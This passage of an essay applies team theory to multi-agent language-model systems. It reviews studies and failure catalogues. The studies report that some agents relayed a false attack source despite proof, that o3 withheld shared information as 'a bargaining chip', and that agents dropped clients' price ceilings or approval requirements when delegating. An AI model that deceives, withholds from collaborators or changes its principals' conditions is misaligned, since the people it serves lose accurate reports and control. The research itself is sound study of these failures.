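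Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider, who could pay each member 1 if output reaches 2, and otherwise pay nothing and keep the output. If one member supplies an effort of 1, the other gains ½ by doing the same and can't gain anything by doing less. But if both supply nothing, neither gains by working alone, so they can still remain there, as the two components did with their old record format.

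### What a reward means for a model

A model with fixed weights gets nothing when a prompt promises it a bonus. The promise is part of the model's observation, and its effect depends on what the model learned in training. Groves's theorem applies to members who maximize their pay, so it doesn't predict this effect.

Rewards have a more direct effect during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Groves's schemes correspond to different training methods. Rewarding each correct step resembles the paid-worker scheme and requires a grader who knows the correct steps. Rewarding every component for the final result, as Park and colleagues did, is a form of profit sharing. A shared reward doesn't show which component deserves the credit, the problem Wu and Lu worked on.

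Holmström's result is less of an obstacle here because a training score is not money, so a designer can give every component the full score. Groves likewise noted that payments could be "success indicators" that need not add up to the payoff. The problem would return if a designer divided the score among the components but penalized each for all the tokens it used, because each would then learn to do too little.

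Real payments matter when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied over 2,500 runs in which agents represented separate clients with shared, partly shared or opposed interests. The agents used models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In sealed-bid auctions, the rule that the highest authorized bid wins led to the intended result even when some bidders were deceptive, and, as in Groves's scheme, nobody had to detect the deception.

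This is an advantage, because the researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against its source. In some security scenarios, an agent had private instructions to conceal which computer an attack came from. It received proof of the true source but still reported a false one.

Whether an action counts as a failure also depends on whom the agent works for. In one dispute over a service outage, the two sides agreed on a credit of $24,000 and passed all ten checks of the outcome. But Shekkizhar and colleagues gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had revealed its client's confidential account of the cause. In a team with free communication, sharing that information would have been harmless or useful.

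They also found that agents sometimes dropped or changed the client's conditions, such as a price ceiling or a required approval, when they passed on part of a task.

### Helping at no cost

In those scenarios, some agents had a reason to withhold information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that removed that reason. Ten copies of a model played the staff of a company for 20 rounds. Each copy started with different pieces of information and always had two tasks, which required four pieces apiece. A public directory showed who had what. Agents could send messages without penalty and kept any piece they sent. Each completed task earned revenue for the agent that submitted it, but every agent's prompt included instructions to cooperate and to maximize the revenue of the whole system.

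The best rule is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this rule completed 204. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many, and the older and weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent as many.

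To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the communication at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests, so agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. A low score suggests they were unwilling to share. In the other version, the system answered every request truthfully, so a low score suggests agents were bad at asking or submitting. The table gives scores as a percentage of the program's. The last two columns are from separate tests, in which the researchers added the best rule to the prompt or offered a bonus for sharing.

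| Model | Original | Requests automated | Answers automated | Rule in prompt | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 76.9 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 33.4 |
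| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking. o3 did nearly as well as the program when others were certain to answer, which implies that it could ask and submit competently. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini chose not to share.

The agents' written reasoning supports this for o3. A search for phrases about withholding, leverage and putting one's own tasks first found them in 39.3 percent of o3's private notes and in none from Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The rules did not require bargaining, and even an agent that cared only about its own revenue would have lost nothing by sending it.

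The conclusion is much weaker for o3-mini. Such phrases appear in only 0.1 percent of its notes, and its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when the system made its requests automatically. Ideal members would do at least as well with automatic requests, since they would make the same requests themselves. o3-mini still answered about three quarters of the automatic requests, but it submitted only 61 percent of the tasks it could have completed, down from 95 percent. The large number of requests may have distracted it, so this version of the test does not measure willingness alone.

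This also weakens the comparison in the paper's title. o3-mini did much better than o3 in the original setting, but their scores were nearly equal in the test of willingness. Across all eight models, the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, this can't rule out a strong positive or negative relationship.

### Instructions and small bonuses

The bonus was $1,000 for each piece of information sent, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. Although the bonus existed only as text, it nearly tripled o3's output. It resembles Groves's paid-worker scheme more than profit sharing, because it rewarded sending information regardless of the result. With the bonus, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more unrequested information, and its score hardly changed.

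Adding the rule to the prompt helped o3 less than the bonus did. If o3 had only misunderstood what to do, the explicit rule should have helped at least as much, so this is some evidence that o3 was acting as if its own revenue mattered. The rule helped GPT-5 mini more than the bonus did, although the automated test had classed both models as unwilling. The kind of failure is therefore a less reliable guide to which remedy will work than Yadav and colleagues suggest.

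The original prompt may have encouraged competition by listing every agent's revenue. When the researchers hid this list, along with public notices and the agents' earlier private notes, output rose by 49 percent for GPT-5 mini and 22 percent for o3, but fell by 15 percent for Sonnet 4. They hid all three together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. All eight models date from 2025 and have stronger successors, which may behave differently.

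### A census of recorded failures

Yadav and colleagues designed their task to expose one kind of failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues a wider range of failures in seven existing multi-agent systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Experts read 150 records of runs without starting from a fixed list of failures, and grouped what they saw into 14 types. A language model then used the resulting catalogue, called MAST, to label 1,642 records.

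The table groups the failure types by how they relate to team theory. In the first group, a component lost information it needed. In the second, a component followed a poor rule for what to ask, tell or check, or when to stop. In the third, a component made a mistake that the theory rules out by assuming perfect reasoning and faithful execution. Each share is a percentage of all recorded failures.

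| Relation to the theory | Failure type | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Loss of conversation history | Recent parts of the record disappear | 2.8% |
| Lost information | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| Poor rule | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Poor rule | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
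| Poor rule | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when it could ask | 6.8% |
| Poor rule | Premature termination | Agents stop before the work is done | 6.2% |
| Poor rule | Ignoring another agent's input | A useful message has no effect | 1.9% |
| Poor rule | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 0.85% |
| Outside the theory | Step repetition | An agent repeats finished work | 15.7% |
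| Outside the theory | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent concludes one thing and does another | 13.2% |
| Outside the theory | Disobeying the task specification | An agent violates a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| Outside the theory | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |
| Outside the theory | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
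| Outside the theory | Disobeying the role specification | An agent takes over another's role | 1.5% |

By this sorting, lost information accounts for 5 percent of the failures, poor rules for 36 percent and mistakes outside the theory for 59 percent. Reasoning-action mismatch is the clearest case of a component that accepts a goal but doesn't act on it. Disobeying the task specification could be another case, or it could result from misreading the specification. None of the types describes a component that pursues a different goal, probably because each of the seven systems was built for a single purpose.

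### How much the sorting depends on judgement

Another reader could reasonably sort several types differently. An agent may fail to recognize when to stop because nobody told it the conditions, which would be missing information. An agent that withholds a fact or fails to ask for one is following a poor rule, but it also leaves some agent without information. Moving these three types into the first group would raise its share from 5 to 25 percent.

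The boundary between the second and third groups is even less firm, because one could call every mistake in the third group a poor rule. But that label would not help predict which of these failures a system will have.

A single event can also fit two types. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, an agent that controlled a phone app had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask for it, and the login failed repeatedly. This is both withholding and a failure to ask for clarification.

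Even labelling the records takes judgement. Researchers measure agreement between labellers with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 between their human experts, and 0.77 between the experts and the model that labelled the full collection. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software experience chose the main category of each failure from only four, which the researchers had derived from MAST. Their kappa was 0.62. *MAESTRO* (2026) finds that different models attribute a failure to different causes even when they judge the same answers.

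The share of each failure type also depends on which systems the researchers chose. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several of the types can occur only if agents communicate. In a software repair test, systems that gave an agent outside advice had many failures in which the agent ignored the advice. That type accounts for only 1.9 percent of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' collection.

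### Predicting failures from the coordination structure

A catalogue made from past runs doesn't show which failures a new design will have. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to predict such failures from a system's communication structure. They compared five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, access to information and limit on the length of each output, but the total number of tokens could vary.

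The agents had to estimate probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the questions resolved after the model's training data ended. The agents couldn't search the web, but they could see the market price, which serves as a probability estimate.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split the average squared error of the forecasts into parts. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. The total is 0.249, which is the same for every arrangement, plus the calibration error, minus the discrimination. The table compares their predictions, which they wrote before running the experiment, with the results:

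| Arrangement | Prediction | Calibration error | Discrimination | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasts, averaged | Moderate calibration error, high discrimination | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Debate | Both fall from round to round | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Low calibration error, moderate discrimination | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Pipeline | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
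| Discussion until agreement | Both very low | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 |

They count three of the five predictions as correct: those for independent forecasts, debate and discussion until agreement. A stricter reader would accept only the one for independent forecasts. The debate prediction was about changes between rounds, but the results compare only final forecasts. Discussion until agreement had the lowest discrimination, as predicted, but it also had the highest calibration error, which was predicted to be "very low" relative to the value the agents settled on. The orchestrator prediction was wrong, and the pipeline prediction was so flexible that any result would have fit it.

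Chance could also explain much of the difference between arrangements. None of the ten pairwise comparisons of total error was statistically significant in the standard test. The most promising comparisons pitted discussion until agreement against three of the other arrangements, and the researchers estimate that confirming those differences would take about 500 questions.

Team theory predicts that ideal members would do equally well in all five arrangements of this experiment, because each arrangement had access to the same evidence. They would also do at least as well as the market, whose error was 0.152, because they could copy its price. No arrangement beat the market. On one question, about an award nomination that did happen, the market gave a probability of 87 percent, and four arrangements gave between 83 and 87 percent. The agents that had to discuss until they agreed settled on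 35 percent.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov matched this case and two others to MAST types only after seeing the results, and they chose the three questions on which the arrangements disagreed most. They matched the nomination case to type 2.4, which they describe as agents settling on different interpretations, but in MAST type 2.4 is information withholding. Their predictions concerned calibration and discrimination, so the experiment didn't test whether a communication structure determines which MAST types occur. They have released the complete records of all the runs, so other researchers could test this by labeling the records with the 14 types.
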